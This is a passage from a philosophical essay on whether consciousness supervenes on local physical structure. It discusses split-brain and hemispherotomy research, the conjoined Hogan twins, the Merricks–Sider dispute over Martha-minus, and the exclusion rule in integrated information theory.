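Block pointed out that two brain states could be exactly alike in themselves even though only one was available for reasoning and report. He compared this to a fish, which is the same type of fish above or below the surface of the water. If access makes a state mental or conscious, whether a piece of brain tissue is doing something mental depends on what it is connected to. Surgeons could in theory keep a slice of visual cortex alive in a dish and stimulate it so that its activity matched that of the same slice in a person looking at a sunset. The slice in the dish would have no access to speech, memory or planning, and nothing else would have access to it.

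Physical structure can still fix the mind even though access depends on a slice's connections, because those connections are part of the physical structure. Let *s* be the physical state of the slice and *c* everything about how it connects and interacts with the rest of the brain. Two slices can match in *s* and differ in access because they differ in *c*. P(x), the complete description of everything physical inside a person, includes both *s* and *c*, so two people who match in P(x) must also match in which of their brain states are accessible to which others. Local supervenience therefore holds for access when we apply it to whole people, though it would fail if we applied it to slices of brain.

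For example, the drugged mice had lost access to a memory that the others could still use, and the researchers could measure the weaker synapses that probably explained the loss. Hurley argues more generally that there is "nothing spooky about relational properties", because a relation between two things is also an intrinsic feature of the larger thing that contains them both. A connection between the hippocampus and the cortex is a relation between those two parts and also an intrinsic feature of the brain.

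## Divided and joined brains

If access depends on connections, cutting or adding them could change which brain tissue belongs to which mind. Surgeons have cut major connections to treat epilepsy, and at least one pair of twins was born with connected brains.

### The split brain

The corpus callosum, a bundle of about 200 million nerve fibres, is the main link between the brain's two hemispheres. In a callosotomy, surgeons cut it to stop seizures spreading from one side to the other. Each hemisphere keeps its connections to the senses, the muscles and the deeper parts of the brain.

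Signals from the left half of the visual field go to the right hemisphere, which also controls the left hand. Signals from the right half go to the left hemisphere, which controls the right hand and, in most people, speech. From the 1960s, Roger Sperry, Michael Gazzaniga and their colleagues tested split-brain patients by flashing pictures to one side at a time. Patients could name a picture shown on the right. When a picture appeared on the left, they said they had seen nothing, but could pick out the matching object with the left hand.

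A patient called Joe saw the word "Texas" on his left and drew a cowboy hat with his left hand, but could not explain why. In *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy*, Bekir, Hopf and colleagues (2025) describe a similar test with "hot" on the left and "dog" on the right. The patient reported only "dog" but drew a fire with the left hand. Neither response combined the two words into "hot dog".

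In another experiment, Joe played a guessing game with himself. Researchers flashed a digit on his left, he guessed aloud, and his left hand pointed up or down until he got it right. De Haan, Corballis and colleagues (2020) suggest in *Split-Brain* that one agent may have known the digit and used the game to find the word for it, although the exchange looks like two agents talking to each other.

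### One agent with split perception?

Outside the laboratory, split-brain patients behave much like anyone else and say they feel unchanged. Even in the laboratory, the division is incomplete. Most patients can't say whether a shape on the left matches one on the right, but they can tell whether two line segments on opposite sides would join up if extended.

In *Split brain* (2017), Yair Pinto and colleagues tested two patients whose corpus callosum had been completely cut. The patients could not compare pictures shown on opposite sides of the visual field. But they could report, in words or with either hand, that something had appeared anywhere in the visual field and where it was. One patient was better at matching pictures to each other when they appeared on the left, and better at matching pictures to words when they appeared on the right. It made no difference whether the patient answered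 aloud or with the left or right hand. If each hemisphere were a separate agent controlling its own hand, the choice of hand should have mattered.

Pinto and two colleagues concluded in *The Split-Brain phenomenon revisited* (2017) that a patient is a single conscious agent with split perception. De Haan and colleagues compare this to a single viewer watching a film whose sound and picture are out of sync.

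Two agents could also produce these results if they coordinated well enough. Gazzaniga and Lukas Volz think patients learn to "cross-cue". For example, one hemisphere might cause a tiny eye movement that shows the other where a picture appeared. Each hemisphere may also have some control over the arm on its own side, and signals may cross through deeper structures that the surgery spares. Cross-cueing resembles two people signalling to each other, so it fits the two-agent view, but signals that cross inside the brain could be part of what makes the patient one agent. Researchers from both camps wrote the 2020 review together and agreed that the evidence could not settle how many agents there are.

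Bekir and colleagues have since tested three more patients (NR, TJ and LJ) with complete cuts and compared them with BT, whose surgeons had left about a centimetre of fibres at the back of the corpus callosum. All four have their main speech areas in the left hemisphere.

| Correct answers | BT | NR | TJ | LJ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting fingers shown on the right | 4 of 4 | 4 of 5 | 3 of 3 | – |
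| Counting fingers shown on the left | 4 of 4 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 3 | – |
| Locating a touch, using the same hand | 10 of 10 | 7 of 8 | 26 of 26 | 3 of 4 |
| Locating a touch, using the other hand | 10 of 10 | 3 of 8 | 4 of 30 | 0 of 3 |
| Naming an object in the right hand | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 6 of 6 | 4 of 5 |
| Naming an object in the left hand | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 1 | 1 of 5 |

When the researchers put an object in TJ's left hand, she insisted that she felt nothing, so they stopped after one trial. Yet she had no trouble using that hand to locate touches on it. She also made only 4 of 12 gestures correctly with her left hand when told what to do, but copied all 9 that the experimenter showed her.

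These results support the classic picture and make it unlikely that Pinto's findings hold for every patient. They don't directly contradict what he found, because counting fingers is harder than noticing that something has appeared. Many of the scores also come from very few trials.

### A centimetre of fibres

BT's results are the most surprising, because he passed all the tests of touch. Anatomists usually assign different functions to different parts of the corpus callosum, and the part that survives in BT is associated mainly with vision. Bekir and colleagues therefore expected him to fail these tests.

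Santander, Bekir and colleagues (2025), in *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers*, scanned BT and five other patients at rest with functional MRI and compared the results with scans of 100 healthy adults. Petrova (2025), in *A severed brain reveals an astonishing power to reroute communication*, reports that four of the six patients had complete cuts, one had about 62 percent of the corpus callosum left, and BT had about 10 percent. Activity in the two hemispheres was much less coordinated after a complete cut, but coordination was close to normal in the two patients with partial cuts.

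Coordinated activity is an imperfect sign of communication, since activity in two hemispheres could rise and fall together if both receive the same input. Members of the same group have scanned eight patients watching a film to investigate this, according to an abstract from the Cognitive Neuroscience Society. The evidence for communication is stronger in BT's case because he could also do what the patients with complete cuts could not.

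It is less clear what BT's case shows about consciousness. The researchers tested whether information passes between the hemispheres, and they define "functional unity" as the absence of the usual split-brain problems. *New findings in split-brain science* (Fernandez, 2025), a university news article, goes further in its subtitle, "Even minimal fiber connections can unify consciousness". The tests don't settle whether BT has one stream of experience, although nothing in his behaviour suggests two.

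In an abstract for the Cognitive Neuroscience Society, Christof Koch has presented split-brain patients as evidence for integrated information theory. According to the theory, a complete cut produces two minds, and the change from one to two happens suddenly at some point during the cutting. BT's good performance with so few fibres might suggest such a threshold, but his brain may instead have reorganised itself around the surviving fibres. Researchers tested him about six years after his operation, whereas at least one patient with a similar remnant still had problems within six months of surgery. Even if test performance does have a threshold, the number of minds needn't change there.

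### Two minds, one mind or partial unity

The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2017) asks whether two psychological beings could share "one body, one face, one voice". A defender of the two-minds view can say yes, because each hemisphere has its own perceptions, memories and intentions. The philosopher Elizabeth Schechter accepts two minds but still counts the patient as one person, partly because neither mind thinks of itself as distinct from the other. The two-minds view may also suggest that both hemispheres were conscious before the surgery, which raises the awkward question of whether both are conscious in everyone else.

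Tim Bayne has defended a version of the one-mind view in which consciousness switches between the hemispheres, with only one supporting it at a time. This would explain why patients seem so ordinary. It is harder to reconcile with tests in which patients seem to process both sides at once, though some of that processing may be unconscious.

Michael Lockwood defended another possibility, partial unity. Two experiences are co-conscious if someone has them together, as when you hear a violin while seeing the violinist. We normally assume that this relation is transitive, which means that for any experiences *a*, *b* and *c*:

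if *a* is co-conscious with *b*, and *b* is co-conscious with *c*, then *a* is co-conscious with *c*.

Partial unity means that this principle is false. Suppose a patient sees a key on the left and a ring on the right while feeling anxious, and the anxiety depends on deeper structures that both hemispheres still share. On Lockwood's view, the patient might experience the key together with the anxiety, and the anxiety together with the ring, but never the key together with the ring. There would then be no clear answer to how many streams of consciousness the patient has.

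Partial unity is hard to imagine, but there may be no single experience to imagine, because nobody would experience the key and the ring together and notice the gap between them. Susan Hurley discussed a more difficult objection, that partial unity would feel the same as having two complete streams, each with its own anxiety. A patient could not tell by introspection whether there was one feeling of anxiety or two. If the difference is real, it must depend on something else, such as whether the same brain process supports the anxiety on both sides.

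Partial unity fits the mixed test results well, since only some information gets across. But the tests show which information is available for which responses, and all three views can allow for that.

### A hemisphere with no way in or out

In a hemispherotomy, usually performed on children with severe epilepsy, surgeons disconnect a damaged hemisphere, or a large part of one, from the rest of the brain. They cut its links to the other hemisphere and to deeper structures such as the thalamus and brainstem. The disconnected tissue stays in the skull and keeps its blood supply, but it controls no muscles and receives no sensory input, except through smell connections that occasionally remain. The patient remains conscious, supported by the other hemisphere.

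Bayne, Seth and Massimini, in *Are There Islands of Awareness?* (2020), ask whether the disconnected tissue could be conscious too. An "island of awareness" is a stream of consciousness that sensory input doesn't shape and that can't be expressed through movement. Less extreme cases make the idea worth taking seriously. In severe Guillain–Barré syndrome, a nerve disease, patients can lose all movement and much of their sensation, yet some later remember having been vividly conscious. A child with an isolated hemisphere can't later report whether it was conscious, because the hemisphere is never reconnected.

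According to Bayne and colleagues, whether an isolated hemisphere can be conscious may depend on whether the brainstem and thalamus contribute to consciousness causally or constitutively. If they contribute only causally, stimulating the hemisphere electrically or chemically might replace the missing input. If their contribution is constitutive, an isolated hemisphere can't be conscious however it is stimulated.

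Early evidence came from functional MRI. Blauwblomme, Demertzi and colleagues (2020), in *Complete hemispherotomy leads to lateralized functional organization and lower level of consciousness*, interpreted the activity in isolated hemispheres as a sign of reduced consciousness. Bauer, Gauvry and colleagues (2026), in *Default-mode network activity is retained in the isolated hemisphere*, scanned 26 patients and 24 healthy people to look for the default-mode network, a set of areas that become more active when people daydream or remember. Eight patients had an isolated hemisphere intact enough to analyse. On average, the network's areas in these hemispheres were still active together, but the usual opposition between the network and other areas was weaker.

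Bauer and colleagues regard the network as necessary for consciousness but not sufficient. It may not even be necessary, because psychedelic drugs can disrupt it while people have vivid experiences. The network also persists in deep sleep and under anaesthesia, so finding it in an isolated hemisphere is weak evidence that anything is conscious there.

Electrical recordings are more informative. In *Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex*, Colombo, Favaro and colleagues (2025) studied ten children. Surgeons disconnected a whole hemisphere in seven of them and a large region at the back and side of one hemisphere in the other three. The researchers compared scalp electrode recordings made before surgery with others made between about seven months and three years afterwards, all while the children were awake.

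After surgery, large slow waves appeared over the isolated cortex, with fewer than two cycles a second. The researchers also measured how the strength of the electrical activity falls as its frequency rises. If S(f) is the power at frequency f, then roughly:

S(f) = k × f^β

Here k is a constant and β, the spectral exponent, is negative. The more negative β is, the more slow activity dominates, as it does in deep sleep and under many anaesthetics. In all ten children, β became more negative in the disconnected cortex. Colombo and colleagues compared the values with those of 44 healthy children recorded awake and asleep. In the isolated cortex, β fell between the values for the two deepest stages of non-dreaming (non-REM) sleep, while in the connected hemisphere it was similar to the waking values.

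There is good reason to link slow waves with a lack of experience. During these waves, cortical neurons repeatedly fall silent together, which interrupts the complex exchanges that many researchers think consciousness requires. In one large survey, about 70 percent of reports from the deepest stage of sleep described no experience.

But many other reports do describe some experience. People with a genetic condition called Angelman syndrome can be awake and conscious despite strong slow waves. Scalp electrodes may also miss small areas where activity remains closer to that of waking. And the isolated cortex was not exactly asleep, since its waves were smaller and longer than those of normal sleep and it lacked spindles, which are short bursts of faster activity.

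Cecconi, Laureys and Annen raise a more general worry in *Islands of Awareness or Cortical Complexity?*. Researchers check measures of consciousness against what whole people say and do, so a value that indicates unconsciousness in a whole person might mean something else in isolated tissue, just as a temperature of 40°C indicates illness in a person but is normal for a bird. Bayne, Seth and Massimini reply that a marker need not define what it indicates, and that isolated brain tissue has much in common with an ordinary brain. Their reply seems right for a hemisphere that used to be part of a working human brain. The recordings therefore make experience there unlikely, though they don't rule it out.

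If an isolated hemisphere did have something like a dream, it would be unclear whose dream it was. The child could not report it, remember it or act on it, so by the standard of access it would not belong to the mind the child can describe. Bayne and colleagues leave open whether there would be a second subject or one subject with two streams of awareness. The isolated tissue would be in the child's head either way, so an experience may not belong to someone just because it occurs inside their skull.

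### Krista and Tatiana Hogan

Krista and Tatiana Hogan, born in British Columbia in 2006, are joined at the head. Brain scans show a band of tissue, which their neurosurgeon called a "thalamic bridge", linking one twin's thalamus to the other's. Because the thalamus relays sensory signals to the cortex, this link might let what one twin senses affect the other's brain.

Susan Dominus described the best-known test in a 2011 article for the *New York Times Magazine*. Doctors covered one girl's eyes and flashed a light in front of the other. They recorded an electrical response from the visual cortex of the girl whose eyes were covered, and got a similar result when they covered the other girl's eyes instead. This suggests that visual signals can cross between the girls, but the girl with covered eyes may not have seen a flash, since visual cortex can respond to things that a person doesn't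 consciously see.

Most of the more striking claims come from the family and journalists. Dominus reported that Krista likes ketchup and Tatiana doesn't, and that Tatiana tried to scrape it off her own tongue when only Krista was eating it. Relatives also say that one twin can name an object that only the other can see, that each can move some of the other's limbs, and that they communicate silently. These reports are consistent with the scans, but they are not controlled experiments. The girls could pick up small movements or sounds from each other, and each knows the other's habits very well. We can be fairly confident that some sensory information passes between them, but much less confident about how much of it becomes conscious.

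### One shared experience or two that match

If Krista eats something sweet and both girls taste it, they might share a single experience, as two people can read the same copy of a newspaper. Or they might have two similar experiences, as when each reader has their own copy.

The philosopher Tom Cochrane argued in a 2021 article, *A case of shared consciousness*, that the twins probably share some experiences. He accepted that practical tests can't settle this directly, and relied instead on the idea that the brain processes particular contents in particular places. If a process in Krista's brain produces the taste and Tatiana has access to the result, Tatiana's brain doesn't need to make a copy.

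The location of the bridge gives some support to the view that the girls have separate experiences. Signals usually pass through the thalamus before the cortex does most of its processing, so the bridge might resemble a cable that feeds two televisions, each of which produces its own picture. The light test fits this view, because both girls' visual areas responded. The result doesn't refute Cochrane, since the girls might share some experiences and have separate versions of others.

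The ketchup story doesn't settle the matter either. If disliking a taste is part of the experience, the girls' experiences differ and so can't be the same experience. If the dislike is only a reaction to the taste, they could share the taste and react differently.

Some philosophers would reject sharing because they think an experience can belong to only one subject. That may be true of every experience most of us have had, but our brains aren't joined to anyone else's, so our experience may not be a good guide to the twins' case. If the twins do share a taste, co-consciousness isn't transitive. Krista experiences the taste together with her private thoughts, and Tatiana experiences it together with hers, but neither experiences the other's private thoughts. Lockwood proposed the same pattern for the split brain, though in the twins' case hardly anyone doubts that there are two people.

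In principle, an experiment could help decide between the two views. If briefly switching off one area of Krista's cortex removed the taste for both girls, they were probably relying on a single process. If Tatiana still tasted it, she must have had a process of her own. Nobody could ethically try this merely to answer a philosophical question.

### Which brain has to match

Changing the connections of a piece of brain can change its role in someone's mind, or whether it has one. But none of these cases is a counterexample to local supervenience, because the physical structure differs each time. BT and TJ differ in many ways, including a centimetre of nerve fibres. The children's brains changed when surgeons cut them, and the Hogans have a bridge between their brains that other twins lack.

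The Hogans do make it harder to say what counts as "inside that person's body". Imagine a girl who is a physical duplicate of Tatiana up to the middle of the bridge, where a machine supplies exactly the signals that Tatiana receives from Krista. If the twins have separate but matching taste experiences, this girl should taste the ketchup just as Tatiana does. If they share a single experience, and the process that supports it is in Krista's cortex, the girl might taste nothing, even though everything on her side of the bridge matches Tatiana's.

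Local supervenience would then fail for Tatiana if her body ends at the middle of the bridge. It could still hold for the twins together, because a complete duplicate of both girls would include the process in Krista's cortex. Terence Horgan's proposal to compare regions of space instead of people would help here, because the region that fixes Tatiana's experiences might include part of her sister's brain.

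## Whether atom-for-atom duplicates must be equally conscious

Local supervenience is normally a claim about whole people. But a person's body minus one finger is also a collection of atoms, and if atoms determine whether something is conscious, they should determine it for that collection too. Merricks (1998) argues in *Against the Doctrine of Microphysical Supervenience* that this idea leads to a contradiction.

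Microphysical supervenience is the principle that if some atoms compose an object, then any other atoms that match them one for one, and that stand in the same spatial, temporal and causal relations to one another, also compose an object. The two objects must share all their intrinsic qualities, including shape and mass. Merricks restricts the relations to these kinds because the principle would otherwise be trivial. If "jointly composing a conscious being" counted as a relation between atoms, then any atoms that stood in the same relations as the atoms of a conscious being would obviously compose a conscious being too.

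Merricks believes that being conscious is an intrinsic quality. By being conscious he means only having a subjective mental life, not having thoughts whose content depends on the thinker's surroundings, as in Twin Earth cases. As a rough test, he suggests that a property is intrinsic if something could have it while being the only thing in existence. Being three feet from a dog fails this test because it requires a dog. Consciousness seems to pass, since many religious believers think that God might never have created anything, and nobody has refuted them by arguing that a solitary being couldn't be conscious.

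### Mary, Martha and Martha-minus

*Maximality and Microphysical Supervenience* (Sider 2003) names the characters in Merricks's argument Mary, Martha and Martha-minus. Mary has lost her right index finger. Martha is just like Mary except that she still has hers. Martha-minus is all of Martha except that finger. We can stipulate that Mary and Martha-minus match atom for atom.

Mary is conscious, so if consciousness is intrinsic, microphysical supervenience implies that Martha-minus is conscious too. Merricks rejects this because Martha is already conscious, and Martha-minus, which lacks one of Martha's fingers, is a different object. If both were conscious, two conscious beings would be sitting in Martha's chair. The same reasoning would apply to all of Martha except a tooth, or all of her except one atom, so there would be thousands of conscious beings in the chair. Merricks concludes that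 Mary and Martha-minus differ intrinsically although their atoms match, so microphysical supervenience is false.

One could reply that Martha-minus doesn't exist. Perhaps the atoms where Martha-minus is supposed to be don't compose a further object. This doesn't save the principle, because matching atoms do compose an object in Mary's case, and the principle requires them to do so wherever they are.

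In Merricks's own version, a woman loses a finger, and he compares the atoms that make up her body just after the loss with those same atoms just before it. One objection is that the injury would disturb the remaining atoms, for example by making blood clot. Merricks answers that we can instead imagine a single atom in her finger vanishing, and consider the first instant of its absence, before the other atoms have reacted.

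If Martha-minus counts as an individual, the argument also threatens local supervenience, since P(Mary) = P(Martha-minus) but only Mary is conscious. A defender could reply by restricting local supervenience to whole people, since the example doesn't include two whole people who match physically but differ mentally. But Merricks's conclusion allows for such people. He imagines someone's atoms being scattered and then returning a year later to exactly their old arrangement. If microphysical supervenience is false, he says, the result might have no mental life.

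### Houses, rocks and conscious beings

Sider replies that being conscious isn't intrinsic. All of a house except one window is not a second house, although it would have been a house if the window had never existed. Whether something is a house therefore depends partly on what is attached to it, so being a house is extrinsic. Sider calls such a property maximal, meaning that large parts of a thing that has the property don't have it themselves. He thinks that being conscious is maximal too, and that Martha-minus isn't conscious because it is a large part of Martha, who is. Microphysical supervenience covers only intrinsic qualities, so the difference between Mary and Martha-minus doesn't contradict it.

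He compares Merricks's argument with an obviously bad one about rocks. A big rock contains many regions that match smaller rocks atom for atom, but we don't count those regions as rocks. We should conclude that being a rock depends on a thing's borders, not that atoms don't settle what is a rock. Yet a rock could be the only thing in existence, so a property can pass Merricks's test without being intrinsic.

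Sider also asks what evidence we have that Martha-minus isn't conscious. We usually judge whether something is conscious from its behaviour or, less often, its anatomy. Martha-minus moves and makes sounds exactly as Martha does, and it contains her entire brain. The only reason to deny that it is conscious seems to be that we count one conscious being per person. According to Sider, we use words such as "rock" and "conscious" this way because it keeps our counts manageable and makes clear which thing we mean.

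He accepts that one finger, or one atom, can't make the difference between a rich mental life and "the consciousness of a doorknob". To explain this, he introduces a second property, consciousness*, which a thing has if it has everything that consciousness requires internally. The two properties are related as follows:

x is conscious if and only if x is conscious* and x is not part of a slightly larger thing that is conscious*.

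Mary and Martha-minus are both conscious*, and this property is intrinsic. Martha-minus fails to be conscious only because of what Sider calls a "technicality".

### Why global supervenience is at stake

The dispute over whether consciousness is intrinsic matters for materialism. On Sider's view, Martha's finger prevents Martha-minus from being conscious, and the finger is part of the physical world. His view is therefore compatible with global supervenience, because any world that matches ours physically will contain a matching finger and so will also match ours in which things are conscious.

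Merricks holds that atom-for-atom duplicates need not be equally conscious. Suppose one world contains only an intrinsic copy of Mary, and another only an intrinsic copy of Martha-minus. The two worlds are physically identical, since each contains the same atoms in the same arrangement. But if consciousness is intrinsic, each copy must match its original, so Mary's copy is conscious and Martha-minus's is not. The worlds would therefore differ mentally without differing physically. Merricks accepts this result. He had used the same kind of reasoning to argue that rejecting microphysical supervenience means rejecting global supervenience too.

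Sider finds it much more plausible that both solitary copies would be conscious. The copy of Martha-minus has a working brain and is not part of a larger person, so there is no reason to exclude it. This seems to be his best point, because we denied that Martha-minus is conscious on the grounds that Martha was already in the chair, and Martha does not exist in the solitary world.

### One atom in a finger

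Merricks had anticipated the reply that consciousness is extrinsic. He says that people who think consciousness depends on physical facts expect it to depend on relevant ones. They would be unhappy to learn that it depends on atoms light years away, and should be just as unhappy if it depends on one atom in a finger. If we have to accept that, he sees little reason to insist that consciousness depends on physical facts at all.

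Hawley (1998), in *Merricks on Whether Being Conscious is Intrinsic*, thinks this worry rests on a confusion. If she grew an extra toe, she would still be conscious, but she would be a slightly bigger thing with the toe as a part. The object that matched her present body would be all of her except the toe, and it would not be conscious. The toe can therefore matter to whether that object is conscious without anyone losing consciousness by gaining a toe. Hawley adds that Merricks has an awkward coincidence to explain. The atoms that compose Mary are separate from any finger and form a conscious being, while the matching atoms in Martha are joined to a finger and don't form one. If consciousness is intrinsic, it is a mystery why these two differences go together.

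Merricks's reply to Sider, *Maximality and Consciousness* (2003), concentrates on consciousness*. If Martha-minus has everything that consciousness requires internally, it has a full inner life, and so do thousands of other large parts of Martha. In Merricks's view, Sider has brought back the crowd of conscious beings and only renamed all but one of them. Merricks also argues that such a crowd would have absurd moral consequences. Some of its members include all of Martha's hair and wouldn't survive a haircut, so cutting her hair would be like committing murder. Martha also couldn't tell by introspection whether she was conscious or merely conscious*, because the two would feel the same.

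The haircut objection assumes that each member of the host has an experience of its own to lose. Sider denies this, because the members share a brain and nearly everything else. Two overlapping stretches of a river can share a waterfall, and no waterfall disappears if we stop counting one of them as a stretch. Similarly, a haircut that ends the existence of some large part of Martha ends no experience. Introspection is more of a problem for Sider. Most of us believe we can tell that we are conscious just by having experiences, but on his view having experiences isn't quite enough to be conscious.

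Merricks also rejects the comparison with rocks. He is more willing to accept that a big rock contains many rocks, or that there are no rocks, than to accept either claim about people. In fact he believes there are no rocks, only atoms arranged like rocks, which few people will find easier to believe than that there are many overlapping conscious* things.

### Conditions and grounds

In *Living without microphysical supervenience* (2021), Moran accepts that Martha-minus isn't conscious and that consciousness is intrinsic, but tries to avoid the conclusion that consciousness is independent of the physical. He relies on grounding (the "in virtue of" relation) and distinguishes grounds from background conditions. When someone strikes a match in a room full of air, we say the striking caused the flame and the oxygen was a background condition that allowed it to. Moran thinks one fact can similarly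 ground another given certain background conditions.

Let M be the complete internal arrangement that Mary and Martha-minus share. According to Moran, Mary is conscious entirely in virtue of having M, but M makes a thing conscious only if that thing is of the right kind, such as a person. Being a person is maximal, so Martha-minus isn't a person and has M without being conscious. Moran concludes that consciousness is still intrinsic, because its ground is entirely internal. On this account, a thing's surroundings matter only to whether it is of the right kind.

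Moran has to give up an attractive principle about grounding. If Fred is handsome in virtue of his symmetrical features and green eyes, anyone with the same features and eyes should be handsome for the same reason. Moran replies that what a property can ground may depend on the kind of thing that has it. He credits Sider with another objection, that Mary and Martha-minus are duplicates in Lewis's sense, so a property that only one of them has can't be intrinsic. Moran answers that Lewis's definition has other problems, and that if consciousness is a basic natural property, the two aren't duplicates.

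Moran explains why Mary and Martha-minus differ, which Merricks does not. But Moran faces a difficulty that Sider avoids. Sider holds that Martha-minus has all the internal features of a conscious being but that we don't count it as one. Moran holds that it has no experience at all, even though it contains a working human brain and would have had experiences if the finger had been missing. He says that borders obviously matter to what kind of thing something is. That is true of houses and people, but it is less obvious that a difference in borders is enough to determine whether something has experiences.

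### The most integrated system

A similar question arises in integrated information theory. Roughly, a system's integrated information, written φ, measures how much of its causal influence on itself depends on its being a whole rather than separate parts. Many overlapping systems in a brain have some integrated information, including a large network, the same network without one neuron, and each half of the network. The theory's exclusion rule allows only one of them to be conscious. In the version that Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, set out, a set of units S is conscious only if:

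φ(S) > φ(S′) for every other set S′ that shares any units with S.

Tononi and Boly (2025), in *Integrated Information Theory*, derive the rule from the claim that every experience is definite. A person's visual experience, for example, includes both sides of the visual field, not just one, and doesn't extend to the back of the head. They infer that the physical basis of an experience must also have definite borders. *Only what exists can cause* (2022) adds a principle of maximal existence, according to which the candidate that would exist the most is the one that actually exists. These reasons are weak. The border of a person's experience shows what that experience includes, but it doesn't rule out smaller or larger experiences that overlap with it.

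Mayeux (2026) proved in *Existence of an infinite family of substrates satisfying all the postulates* that some simple circuits satisfy the rule. Each circuit is a ring of units that can be on or off. At every step, a unit turns on if an odd number of units are on among itself and its next two neighbours clockwise. If the ring has at least eight units and the number of units isn't a multiple of three, φ is greater than 4 for the whole ring and less than 4 for every part. If the theory is right, and the ring isn't part of something with a higher φ, the whole ring is conscious and no part of it is.

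Blackmon (2021), in *Integrated Information Theory, Intrinsicality, and Overlapping Conscious Systems*, uses the exclusion rule to construct a case much like Mary and Martha-minus. Suppose a circuit is part of a larger system with a higher φ, so it isn't conscious. Someone builds an exact duplicate and connects it to simple devices that send it the same signals at the same times as the original receives from its surroundings. The duplicate isn't part of anything with a higher φ, so it is conscious. The two circuits match internally and go through the same changes, but only the duplicate is conscious.

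In principle, the same could happen to a person. Blackmon imagines neuroscientists who embed your brain in a larger system with a higher φ without changing the brain's own activity. If the exclusion rule is correct, you would stop being conscious, so local supervenience fails for experience itself in whole brains as well as in odd objects such as Martha-minus. Sider could say that Martha-minus fails to be conscious only because of how we use the word "conscious", but that defence doesn't help here, because the theory implies that the embedded brain really feels nothing.

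### Three claims in conflict

Mørch (2019), in *Is Consciousness Intrinsic?*, compares having the most integrated information (φ) with being the tallest person in a room. Someone can stop being the tallest without shrinking if a taller person walks in. Mørch imagines scientists connecting human brains in a grid. Each brain starts with a higher φ than the grid, but the grid's φ grows with every brain they add. When they connect, say, the trillionth brain, the grid's φ exceeds that of the individual brains, and all of them lose consciousness at once, even though most are so far from the new connection that nothing inside them has changed. Tononi has pointed out that random noise in the connections would eventually stop the grid's φ from growing. Mørch replies that a noiseless grid still seems possible in principle, and that the noise might not matter if the grid were made of simpler conscious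 things.

This conflicts with the ordinary belief that whether someone is conscious depends only on what they are like in themselves. It also seems to conflict with the theory's own first axiom, which states that experience is intrinsic. Mørch thinks that the theory can avoid contradicting itself, because the axiom means that an experience exists for the one who has it. An experience could do that and still depend on its surroundings. The conflict with the ordinary belief remains, and Mørch argues that it affects almost every theory of consciousness, because three plausible claims can't all be true:

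- Consciousness is intrinsic.
- Conscious systems do not overlap.
- More basic properties, such as physical ones, make up consciousness.

Global workspace theory is an example. If a brain network can make information widely available, the same network minus one neuron usually can too. If being such a network is all it takes to be conscious, both networks are conscious, and they overlap. A defender of the theory could say that only the largest one counts, but then whether a network is conscious depends on whether it is part of a larger such network.

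Blackmon would give up the second claim and drop the exclusion rule, so that both circuits in his example are conscious. Sider's point about Martha makes this less extravagant than it may sound for networks that differ by one neuron, since they share almost everything, but the point is harder to apply to a brain and a nation. Mørch notes that without the exclusion rule, any system with some integrated information would be conscious, including social groups and even the solar system. Dropping the rule also would not make consciousness fully intrinsic, because the theory treats everything outside a system as fixed background when calculating φ, and a different background can change φ even if the system's own state is the same.

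Mørch suggests dropping the third claim instead. On this proposal, the simplest physical things have a very basic kind of consciousness, and a law of nature makes them fuse into a single mind when they form a system with the most integrated information. Consciousness could then be intrinsic even though its cause is not, just as a person's height is intrinsic although diet affects it. Blackmon objects that the free circuit would still be conscious and its embedded duplicate would not, whether having the most integrated information constitutes consciousness or causes it.

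### Putnam's swarm of bees

Philosophers had proposed rules against minds within minds long before integrated information theory. In *The Nature of Mental States* (1967), Putnam argued that being in pain is a matter of an organism's functional organisation, meaning how its states relate to one another, to what it senses and to what it does. He added that an organism that can feel pain can't be divided into parts that each have the right kind of organisation. He included this condition to keep a swarm of bees from counting as a single thing that feels pain.

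Putnam's rule doesn't exclude Martha-minus. We can divide Martha into Martha-minus and a finger, but this doesn't break the rule because the finger lacks the organisation that pain requires. The rule is compatible with local supervenience because it disqualifies a whole on the basis of its parts, and two swarms that match internally must contain matching bees. Sider's maximality instead disqualifies a part because of the whole around it, which a duplicate of the part may lack. Integrated information theory's exclusion rule could disqualify either the bees or the swarm, depending on which had the higher φ.

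But Putnam's rule also has odd results. If each half of a split-brain patient had the organisation needed for pain, the patient as a whole could not feel pain. And if biologists discovered that each of Martha's cells could feel pain, the rule would imply that she had never had a headache.

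## What dependence on context means for materialism

Merricks held that two physically identical worlds could differ in which things are conscious, a difference that would refute materialism. The cases behind content externalism are less drastic, since Oscar and his twin think different things but also have physically different surroundings. Externalism therefore threatens only versions of materialism on which a person's thoughts are entirely inside the body. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge* reports that serious philosophical work now rarely questions Burge's view. That is probably too strong, since the view still has critics, but many people accept both externalism and materialism and need to know whether the two are compatible.

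### Types and tokens

Philosophers distinguish types from tokens. The word "banana" contains six letter tokens but only three letter types, and the same distinction applies to mental states. The type identity theory, which Putnam used the example of the octopus to argue against, identifies each type of mental state with a type of brain state. Oscar and his twin share every type of brain state. If believing that water is wet were one of these types, the twin would believe it too, but according to externalists he doesn't. Multiple realizability had already suggested that no single type of brain state is necessary for a belief, and externalism implies that, for some beliefs, no type is sufficient either.

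A type identity theorist could limit the theory to pains and other experiences, which many externalists think physical duplicates share. Or the theorist could identify a belief about water with a larger physical state that includes water and the believer's past contact with it.

Functionalism has the same problem if it defines mental states only by causes and effects that stop at the skin. Oscar's belief and his twin's respond to the same stimulation of the sense organs and lead to the same movements, so they would count as the same belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two responses. Fodor suggested that a state's internal role makes it a belief rather than a desire, while a separate, externalist theory explains what it is about. Block described a "long-arm" functionalism, in which the roles include things outside the body. Oscar's belief then helps him to see and drink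 water, while his twin's helps him to see and drink twater. Bernard Kobes, in a chapter of Koons and Bealer's *The Waning of Materialism* (2010), calls such proposals "excessively programmatic", because nobody has worked out the roles in detail.

The token identity theory is weaker. It identifies each particular thought, such as one Oscar had at noon, with a particular physical event, but it doesn't require all thoughts of that type to be the same type of physical event. Davidson's view that every mental event is also a physical event is one such theory. Twin Earth doesn't obviously refute it, because events in two brains could match internally and still be about different things, much as two matching banknotes can differ in value.

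### Whether a thought could have had a different content

Burge argues that the token identity theory also fails. Let *b* be the brain event that accompanies the arthritis patient's thought, one morning, that he has arthritis in his thigh.

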